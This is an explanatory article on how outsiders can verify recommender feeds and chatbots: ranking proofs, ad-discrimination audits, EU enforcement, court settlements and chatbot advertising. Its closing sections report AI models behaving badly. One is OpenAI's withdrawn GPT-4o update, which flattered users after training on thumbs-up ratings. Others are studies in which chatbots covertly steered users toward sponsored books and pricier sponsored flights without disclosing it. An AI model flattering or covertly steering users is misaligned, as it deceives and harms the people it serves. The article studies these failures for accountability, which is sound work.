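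The proof has to show that the weights and the model are the committed ones, that the model produced these four predictions from the committed inputs, and that each product and sum is correct. It also has to show that A ranks above B, by showing that A's score minus B's, 400 − 350 = 50, is a small number that isn't negative. The arithmetic wraps around at an enormous prime number *P*, as a clock does at 12. To put B first, the platform would have to show that 350 − 400 is small, but −50 wraps around to *P* − 50, which is enormous, so the check fails.

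A model may need millions of such steps, and the reader's phone can't repeat them all, especially as it isn't allowed to see the numbers. Instead, the platform encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. It combines them into a polynomial *C*(*x*) that equals zero at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *N* if all *N* steps are correct. In that case *C*(*x*) divides exactly by *Z*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − *N*), so the platform can supply a quotient *Q*(*x*) for which

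*C*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) × *Z*(*x*)

If even one step is wrong, no such quotient exists. After the platform commits to its polynomials, a hash function generates a random value of *x* at which to test the equation. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than their degree, perhaps a few million, and there are about 10<sup>76</sup> values to choose from. A false proof therefore has practically no chance of passing. The platform adds random terms to its polynomials so that their values at the tested point reveal nothing about the secret numbers.

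Finally, the phone checks the equation, confirms that the proof refers to the published commitment, and compares the proved order with the order of the posts on the screen. If the platform has changed a weight since publishing the commitment, it can't produce a valid proof.

### The cost of a proof

Checking a proof takes little computation, but making one takes far more than the original calculation. In *ZKML*, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) tested their system on the recommender model that Twitter (now X) had released, which has about 48 million parameters. Proving one prediction took about six minutes on a large server, and checking the proof took a small fraction of a second. X scores about 1,700 candidates each time it builds a feed, so proving every score for one feed would occupy that server for about a week.

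Proofs have become much faster since then. *ZKML* needed about an hour to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *zkGPT* (2025) reduced that to less than 25 seconds. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced proofs for models with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes. If Twitter's old model benefited as much as GPT-2 did, proving one prediction would take two or three seconds, and proving a whole feed would take a little over an hour. X's current model may well be larger than the old one.

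X's model scores each candidate without reference to the others, which would help because the platform can prove the scores one at a time. It could greatly reduce the computation by proving scores only for the 35 or so posts it shows the user. But that would show only that those posts were in the right order, and the platform could still suppress a post by leaving it out of the set. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the rejected candidates and the retrieval stage that found them.

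Checking random feeds is more realistic than proving every feed. The platform would publish a commitment to each feed as it served it, and an auditor would later pick some at random and demand proofs. If 1% of feeds departed from the formula, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. They would probably miss special treatment for a few accounts, so the auditor should also pick feeds in which particular authors might have appeared.

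The proof would also be valid if the platform calculated the ranking correctly from false inputs. A reader could confirm that the committed history includes her own likes, but she couldn't tell whether the platform had attached a false spam label to a post before ranking it.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

If X solved all of these problems and attached a valid proof to every feed, users would know that the published formula had ranked the posts in their feeds, with the same weights for everyone. This would settle some disputes. For example, many people suspect that X secretly boosts Musk's posts, and a proof could show that no step in the ranking depended on who the author was. A company could also keep its weights secret and still prove a limit on them, such as that a reply never counts for more than ten likes.

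The proof would confirm that the model predicted a 0.4% chance of a reply, but not that this prediction was accurate or that the reply would be friendly. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes X's ranking as counting outrage as interest, and a ranking with that fault would still pass every check. A platform could just as easily prove that it had followed a formula designed to make people angry.

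A proof would also not reveal how X chooses its weights. The weight on "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, two increases of exactly 10%. By early December it had reached −55.72. These increases alone don't show growing concern for what readers dislike, because the weight on likes rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, which reduced the penalty from 86 times the weight on a like to 79 times.

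The even steps suggest that engineers raised the weight a little at a time and watched the results. They may have kept each increase because readers were more satisfied or because readers stayed longer. The code would be the same in either case, and only the records of X's experiments would show the reason.

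## What auditors, regulators and courts can check from inside

A company has little reason to publish records of its own experiments, but auditors, regulators and courts can sometimes make it show those records. The most complete example so far comes from advertising. After researchers found that Facebook was showing job and housing ads to very different groups of people, its owner, Meta, agreed to numerical limits, an outside reviewer and four years of court supervision.

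### From skewed ads to a numerical limit

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads and requested the same audience for each. Facebook chose who in that audience saw each ad. Some ads for lumber industry jobs reached viewers who were 90% male, while some for supermarket cashier jobs reached viewers who were 85% female. The racial makeup of viewers also differed between housing ads.

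The researchers found two causes of the skewed delivery. Advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an ad with a small budget won more of its auctions for men. Facebook also predicted which groups would find an ad relevant. To separate those predictions from users' reactions, the researchers made some images almost transparent, so people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Delivery remained skewed, so Facebook's software must have been using the images to decide who saw the ads.

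The US housing department investigated Facebook's housing ads and referred the case to the Justice Department, which settled with Meta in June 2022. The penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page. Meta also had to build software, which it called the Variance Reduction System, to correct the skew in who saw housing ads.

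Variance here has a simpler meaning than in statistics. Suppose women account for 50% of all the ads recently shown to people who fit a landlord's targeting, but 62% of the showings of the landlord's own ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps for the two sexes:

variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.62| + |0.50 − 0.38|) = 0.12

The landlord's ad therefore has a variance of 12%, and Meta would have to move 12 of every 100 showings from women to men to remove it. The baseline counts showings over the past 30 days, so heavy users count for more. If there are equal numbers of men and women but men see 50% more ads, the baseline is 60% male, and an ad that goes 60% to men has no variance. For race, Meta applies the same formula to four groups and estimates each person's race from surname and postcode.

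The settlement's targets specify how many housing ads must stay within a limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

While an ad runs, the system measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers Meta's bid for particular viewers in the ad auction. The model that makes these adjustments uses a numerical summary of each viewer and the latest variance to predict which adjustment will bring the audience closer to the baseline. It does not receive anyone's race or sex.

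### What the reviewer could see

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing ad shown at least 300 times. Each row gave how many times the ad was shown to each group, the baseline and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance, counted how many ads fell within the limits and compared the result with the targets.

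Guidehouse's check could catch an error in Meta's arithmetic but not in its data. If Meta had miscounted how many women saw an ad, Guidehouse would have repeated the mistake, because it had no privileged access to Meta's systems and ran no ads of its own. Meta also added noise to the figures to protect users' privacy, which made them harder to verify. For the first period, Guidehouse created synthetic data to supplement its analysis because disaggregated data was not available.

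The agreement appeared to allow a more searching review than the one Guidehouse describes. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta must make available "any information necessary to verify compliance", with the court settling any dispute. But the reviewer's task was to verify compliance "with the agreed-upon metrics", which can be interpreted narrowly. Guidehouse says its job is to review each of Meta's compliance reports and verify that Meta met the metrics. A reviewer with that job has little reason to ask whether more people were seeing housing ads, or what drawbacks the correction had.

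### Checking the remedy with $20 ads

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. Meta applies it to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing. The researchers took ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and a university, and ran each one twice, once declared as a housing ad and once not. They built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex, and balanced them between Black and white people and between men and women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

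They ran 36 such pairs, 18 to measure variance by race and 18 to measure variance by sex. Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, and with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was usually below 5% even without the system.

These results depend on an estimated baseline, because outsiders can't see the one Meta uses. The researchers used the average audience of the ads the system had corrected. This favours the system, because the audiences of any set of ads tend to be near their own average. But some of the corrected ads differed greatly in appeal and still ended up with similar audiences, which is unlikely if the system did nothing. The evidence that Meta kept the narrow promise is therefore good.

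The benefit to people looking for a home is less clear. For the same money, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, so the skew shrank partly because the favoured group lost access. The study also tested a simpler method that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss therefore comes from Meta's design and could be avoided without giving up fairness.

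The settlement's metric counts showings, not people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex if the baseline were half men and half women. The targets also count every ad equally, however often it is shown. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller ads, which would leave most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement permits this, but they don't show that Meta has done it, and they recommend that the reviewer check.

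Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads seems to have had much less effect. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as housing, about 43% to 44% of the people who saw it were Black. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no correction. This evidence comes from one ad and three repetitions, but it is consistent with Meta having legally binding targets only for housing.

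The court's supervision ended on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Anyone can check whether the system still works by repeating the paired ads, which requires a budget of $1,440 for all 36 pairs and no cooperation from Meta. This is possible only because the settlement defined Meta's promise as a number that outsiders can estimate.

### What European law requires of a feed

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to much more than one kind of ad, but its standards are less exact. Every platform except the smallest must state the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The platform with posts A and B could comply by saying that it considers likes, replies and reports, and that replies count most because they show interest. It wouldn't have to reveal the weight of 10.

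Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's behaviour and traits. Users can check whether this version exists, but it doesn't have to have a different goal. A feed of whatever is most popular in the user's country would qualify, even though it still selects for engagement, using what other people have engaged with instead of predicting what the user will engage with.

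These platforms must also assess each year whether their services create serious risks, for example to elections, children or users' mental health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider the recommender's design. This duty comes closest to addressing a feed's goal, because a company that ranks by watch time may have to explain how that affects depressed teenagers, although the law still allows it to choose that goal.

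Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study these risks. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list A/B test results as one example of the data researchers can request. Those results could show which changes a company tried, how each affected satisfaction and time spent, and which ones the company kept. No other duty in the law gives outsiders such direct evidence of a launch metric. But a company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, and its experiments are among the things it most wants to protect.

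### What a yearly audit can test

The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. An auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the platform still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

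The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act. Because none of those duties prescribes a goal, a platform can pass every part of the audit with a feed built to maximise minutes watched. A favourable opinion is therefore not evidence that the feed serves its users.

An audit could still test whether a company describes its feed truthfully, but some methods give stronger evidence than others. For the disclosure about posts A and B, an auditor could confirm that the statement appears in the terms of service and that an engineer agrees with it, but this would only check the paperwork. The auditor could instead take 10,000 recorded feeds, remove the reply predictions from the formula, and measure how much the order changes, then do the same with the like predictions. If removing replies moved few posts while removing likes moved many, the statement that replies matter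 most would be false. The Commission's audit rules allow this kind of experiment.

Auditors face the same choice with risk assessments. They can check that a document mentions self-harm and lists some safeguards, or they can use viewing records to measure how often the feed shows one video about self-harm after another. Readers can tell which kind of check an audit report describes by looking for the sample size, what the auditor changed and what result would have counted as a failure. Guidehouse's reports on Meta's ads had a clear threshold for failure, but Meta supplied the sample and all its contents.

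An audit can also go out of date quickly. One that covered only the weights X published in August 2026, and not how the company approves and records changes, would have done so within weeks.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, can demand internal documents, order a company to explain its algorithms and give access to them, and require it to keep records, all without waiting for an audit. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommender until the end of that year. Such an order is one of the few ways an investigator can see how and why a ranking changed, even if nobody was checking at the time.

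The Commission has used its powers most against TikTok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode", and it suggested that TikTok change the design of its app (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

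On 10 July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta's Instagram and Facebook, Euronews reported in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Meta could be fined up to $12 billion if it doesn't disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anyone with a phone can check whether a company has removed infinite scroll and autoplay. The 6 November finding on TikTok's For You feed goes further, because it concerns the ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believe the finding is the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge engagement-based recommendation on a major platform, and that one official said it was "addressing a business model".

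Investigators also found that TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but hadn't properly analysed them or set suitable safeguards. The case therefore depends on the Commission judging the quality of TikTok's analysis, which takes more expertise than checking that it listed the risks and gives TikTok more to dispute.

The official's remark about a business model may overstate what the law can do. TikTok could satisfy the Commission by breaking up long runs of videos about sadness while still ranking everything else by engagement. It would then have a limit on one harm, as Meta had for housing ads, but no equivalent of the 10% threshold. Suppose 2% of all videos concern sadness or isolation, but such videos make up 30% of the next hundred shown to people who linger on ten of them. A rule keeping that share below 10% would give TikTok a clear target, and researchers could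 check compliance with artificial accounts. The requirement for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures leaves TikTok and the Commission to argue about whether 15% is good enough.

All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November finding as the fifth in the proceedings against TikTok and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences. The German group argues that the Commission could already step in. TikTok can change its ranking at any time, so even a thorough investigation may describe a version of the feed that is no longer in use.

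### What companies reveal in court

American courts have produced some of the best public evidence of what companies want their feeds to increase, because plaintiffs can demand emails and planning documents and question executives under oath. That is how the Los Angeles jury saw Meta's internal goals and "milestones" for time spent. Employees wrote these documents to run the business, so they are more believable than a statement written for the public.

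In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to techyes' *Social media lawsuits meta facebook instagram tiktok*. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict, and both companies said they planned to appeal. Meta also lost a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, which cost it $375 million.

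A negligence verdict means the jurors thought a company had failed to take reasonable care. It doesn't show which goal they thought the feed had, or whether they gave more weight to the ranking, the notifications or the warnings. The documents are more informative, but lawyers on each side choose the ones that help their case. Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 email is good evidence of Meta's goal in 2015, but it doesn't disprove his testimony that the company has since dropped such goals.

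Settlements also limit what becomes public. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that Meta settled with a Kentucky school district in May, less than four weeks before trial. In August it settled with the states less than ten days into a trial that was expected to last through October. That settlement brought changes to the apps much sooner than a verdict and appeals would have, but it also kept two months of testimony and exhibits from becoming public.

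### The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states

The August settlement partly makes up for that loss by giving an auditor continuing access. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. The auditor can examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal communications, question its staff, and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

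This is far more access than Guidehouse had. The arrangement also lasts longer, since most obligations run for ten years. The courts can enforce or modify them. A federal judge approved the settlement on the day it was announced, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

The auditor evaluates whether Meta has carried out the terms, many of which are easy to test with internal data. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. The auditor can search the logs for teenage accounts that were active at 1 a.m. or for more than two hours in a day.

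Such a search will miss teenagers whom Meta has classified as adults. If Meta misclassifies one teenager in ten and the limit works for the rest, the logs will show full compliance even though those misclassified teenagers have no limit. Meta must therefore meet thresholds for accuracy in telling children, teenagers and adults apart, and the auditor will need a way to check people's ages that doesn't rely on Meta's guesses.

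None of the settlement terms that Bansal and Hendrix list restricts the metrics Meta uses to choose changes to its feeds. The daily limit does reduce what Meta gains from keeping the heaviest users online, because it caps their use at two hours. But a teenager who uses Instagram for 46 minutes a day, the average that Meta's milestones projected for all users in 2026, is more than an hour below the limit. An auditor reading the internal documents might well notice changes that raise her use to 60 minutes, but Meta could keep all of them without breaching the settlement.

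Jennifer King of Stanford University criticised the settlement for leaving infinite scroll unchanged. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that it relies on parental controls instead of addressing "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". Meta says that teenagers will be able to make a non-personalised feed their default and that parents can require it, but Jain's objection still applies when neither the teenager nor the parent does so.

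How much the public will learn is uncertain. JURIST reports that summaries of the auditor's findings will be public. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states seem to have to keep the full reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. People could read in a summary that the daily limit works without learning what share of teenagers it misses.

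About $5 billion of the $17 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and making comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also tighten its limits on teenagers' use. This gives the states a reason to pursue those companies and reduces the risk that teenagers will move to an app with no limit.

### Who checks TikTok's American feed

TikTok's American operation has a different kind of inspector, the joint venture that took it over in January 2026. The takeover followed a 2024 law that the United States passed to force the app's sale, because of fears that the Chinese government could use it to collect data or influence what Americans see. The venture is meant to retrain the recommender on American users' data. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and users never had to switch to a new app, according to *bytedance*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Bode and Gellis on the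 technology site Techdirt.

TikTok's chief executive told staff in December 2025 that Oracle, the American cloud-computing company, would audit the venture's compliance with national security terms agreed with the government. Because Oracle also hosts the algorithm, it has better technical access than almost any outside auditor. But it is also a supplier to the venture and owns 15% of it, ties that would bar an accountant from auditing the venture's accounts.

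An audit against national security terms can cover who has access to the code, where the data is stored and whether ByteDance can alter the ranking. Oracle could establish all of that without checking whether the feed maximises watch time or whether its new owners favour some political views over others. The announcement did not include the terms or a commitment to publish Oracle's findings, so users can't tell what passing the audit would mean. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argued that the deal had made the main problems critics saw in TikTok considerably worse.

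Federal oversight of TikTok may also have shrunk. According to Raw Story's *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026), a $400 million settlement of child-safety claims removed a federal monitoring requirement separate from Oracle's role. The article relies on insiders critical of the deal.

Outsiders can still look for changes in what the app shows, for example by repeating the phone-based audit from the 2024 presidential race to see whether the political balance has shifted since the sale. They could not tell from the results whether the new owners had intended a shift, because retraining the model on American data might cause one by itself.

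### Access, independence and later changes

| Route | What the checker can see | Who does the checking | How it can detect later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Meta's housing ads | Totals that Meta supplied | A firm that Meta proposed and paid | New figures every four months, until June 2026 |
| Paired test ads | What any advertiser can see | Independent researchers | Anyone can repeat the test |
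| Yearly audit under EU law | Internal data, systems and staff | A firm that the platform chooses and pays | One check a year |
| EU data access | Data for an approved study, possibly including A/B tests | Independent researchers | Only through a new request |
| Commission investigation | Documents and algorithms it demands | A public regulator | Orders to keep records of changes |
| Lawsuit | Emails, plans and testimony | Opposing lawyers | Little, because evidence concerns the past |
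| Auditor for the states' settlement | Staff, systems, raw data and internal documents | A firm that Meta and the states choose together | Continuing access, mostly for ten years |
| Oracle's audit of TikTok | The algorithm on Oracle's own servers | A part-owner and supplier | Continuous access, with no promise to publish |

Greater access has not reliably produced better evidence. Researchers who bought $20 ads learned more about the effects of Meta's correction than a reviewer with official data, because they studied a question the reviewer was not required to examine. The states' auditor has the best combination of access and independence, but can hold Meta only to the terms of the settlement. Of these routes, lawsuits have revealed the most about goals, but they require someone who has been harmed and who refuses to settle before the evidence comes out.

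A regulator could ask a platform for a yearly list of every change it had tested on users, the effect on each metric it measured, and whether it kept the change. Suppose the list showed 40 changes that raised satisfaction and lowered time spent, of which the company kept three, and 40 that lowered satisfaction and raised time spent, of which it kept 35. The regulator could tell without seeing the code that the company was pursuing time spent over satisfaction. To hide a change by leaving it off the list, the company would have to falsify the records its own engineers use. An auditor could check for omissions by picking dates at random and comparing the list with what the servers were running.

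## Chatbots that recommend and carry advertising

A chatbot asked which tent to buy picks a few from thousands, as a shop's recommender does, and gives some reasons. It makes the same kind of selection when it cites sources or suggests a next step. But an auditor can't record a ranked list or look up each tent's score, because neither exists. The language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and a preference for one brand may appear only as a warmer adjective or an omitted drawback.

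A chatbot's goal is also set in more places than a feed's. Training feedback makes some kinds of answer more likely. The company running the chatbot places written instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of each conversation, and these can tell the model to favour a partner's products. The company also uses product metrics to decide which version of the model to release. X could publish the weight its feed-ranking formula gives a reply. Chatbot developers weight several signals too, but they do so during training. Only the effects remain in the model's parameters, so publishing the parameters would not reveal how the signals were weighted.

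### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

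Users can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings, as YouTube does with its star ratings. The predicted rating becomes one term in a weighted sum.

Suppose a man writes that he has quit his job to sell homemade hot sauce, and asks whether this is a good plan. A frank answer that asks about his savings scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a common form of this training moves the odds of flattery to

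*e*<sup>(*R*<sub>flattering</sub> − *R*<sub>frank</sub>)/*β*</sup>

where *R* is an answer's total reward and *β* controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. The table uses a *β* of 0.1.

| Weight on thumbs-up | Weight on main signal | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
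| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 65% |

When the thumbs-up signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still has the higher reward, but flattery is almost five times as common as it was without the signal. Developers can therefore make a model more flattering even while rewarding frank answers more than flattering ones.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

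In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

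The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

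OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on evidence similar to that used in training. Its A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval will do well on measures of approval, as Goodhart's law would predict. No test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

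OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment, and its account gives no weights. Only OpenAI can test the diagnosis directly, by training the same update again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models. Outsiders can much more easily check whether a later model is less sycophantic, by giving successive models hundreds of rash plans and false claims and counting how often each one agrees.

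### "Time spent" and return visits

Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks, it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

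Return visits can also rise through habit or compulsion. OpenAI could truthfully say that it doesn't aim for time spent and still keep whichever model brings people back most often. The usage patterns in its A/B tests might include time spent or return visits. The company's experiment records would be the best evidence of which measures it uses, but only a regulator or a court could demand them. Outsiders can count how often answers end with an offer to continue and judge whether those offers help with the original task, but a helpful offer may look the same as one meant to keep the user chatting.

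The statement also dates from six months before ChatGPT began carrying advertising. OpenAI now has more to gain from longer conversations, because each reply is another place for an ad.

### Advertising by late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. By the end of August the ad business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in October.

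The company's central promise has stayed the same. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), last updated in August, says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that ads are labelled and separate from the answer. It also says that advertisers can't see people's chats and receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

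OpenAI has changed other rules. In February it ruled out ads near topics such as health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. OpenAI also said in February that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a more commercial system, which covered 89 countries by October. One part searches for ads that match the conversation, and a language model suggests candidates. The system checks them for relevance and likely engagement, then an auction sets the placement and price. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the answer.

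OpenAI helps advertisers measure conversions and is exploring regional experiments to find out how many sales its ads cause. Advertisers can also hire outside firms to check what they gain. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per credited customer on ChatGPT than through paid search, though credited customers may include people who would have joined anyway. Users have only OpenAI's summary of how ads affect them. In March, OpenAI said that ads had no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it did not define the metrics or give figures.

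Competitors have made different choices about where ads appear. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists their official policies as of May 2026. Google's allowed ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI-written summaries in its search results, while Microsoft's kept paid ads separate from the answer.

Anthropic decided to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* says the company wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests", and rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. According to *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free, Calls AI Conversations a 'Space To Think'*, the company had found that many conversations concern sensitive or personal matters, and it argued that advertising would create an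 incentive to increase engagement.

Users can check for sponsored links, but a hidden placement would be harder to spot. Outsiders can't see the contracts and payment records that could show whether anyone had paid for one. The pledge removes one motive for steering users, but it doesn't cover how Anthropic chooses between versions of Claude. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, so it still benefits when people come back.

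### Do shoppers notice?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and randomly chose one in five books to be sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

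| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but instructing the models to persuade made a large one. The models praised the sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. These two tactics were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary the tactics experimentally.

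The effect of the labels is uncertain. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of about 12 points. The two groups took part a few weeks apart. Labels may help somewhat, but they clearly did not bring choices back to the level of the search page.

A satisfaction survey would not have exposed the steering either, because every chatbot group rated the experience more highly than people who used search did. Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, which the researchers take as a sign of real conviction. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The researchers call this drop modest, but it represents roughly one in seven of those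 who had kept their book.

The experiment covered one session and one cheap product, and the chatbots were instructed to sell. It shows what a company could do with a sponsored chatbot, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT does.

### The user's interest against the sponsor's

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a gentler instruction. The models acted as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

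Claude 4.5 Opus favoured the sponsored flight least of those four models, but in a related test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. These models have since been replaced, so the rates may be out of date. The results still show that testing a model is not enough to verify a product built on it, because one sentence in the system prompt can change whose interests the answers serve.

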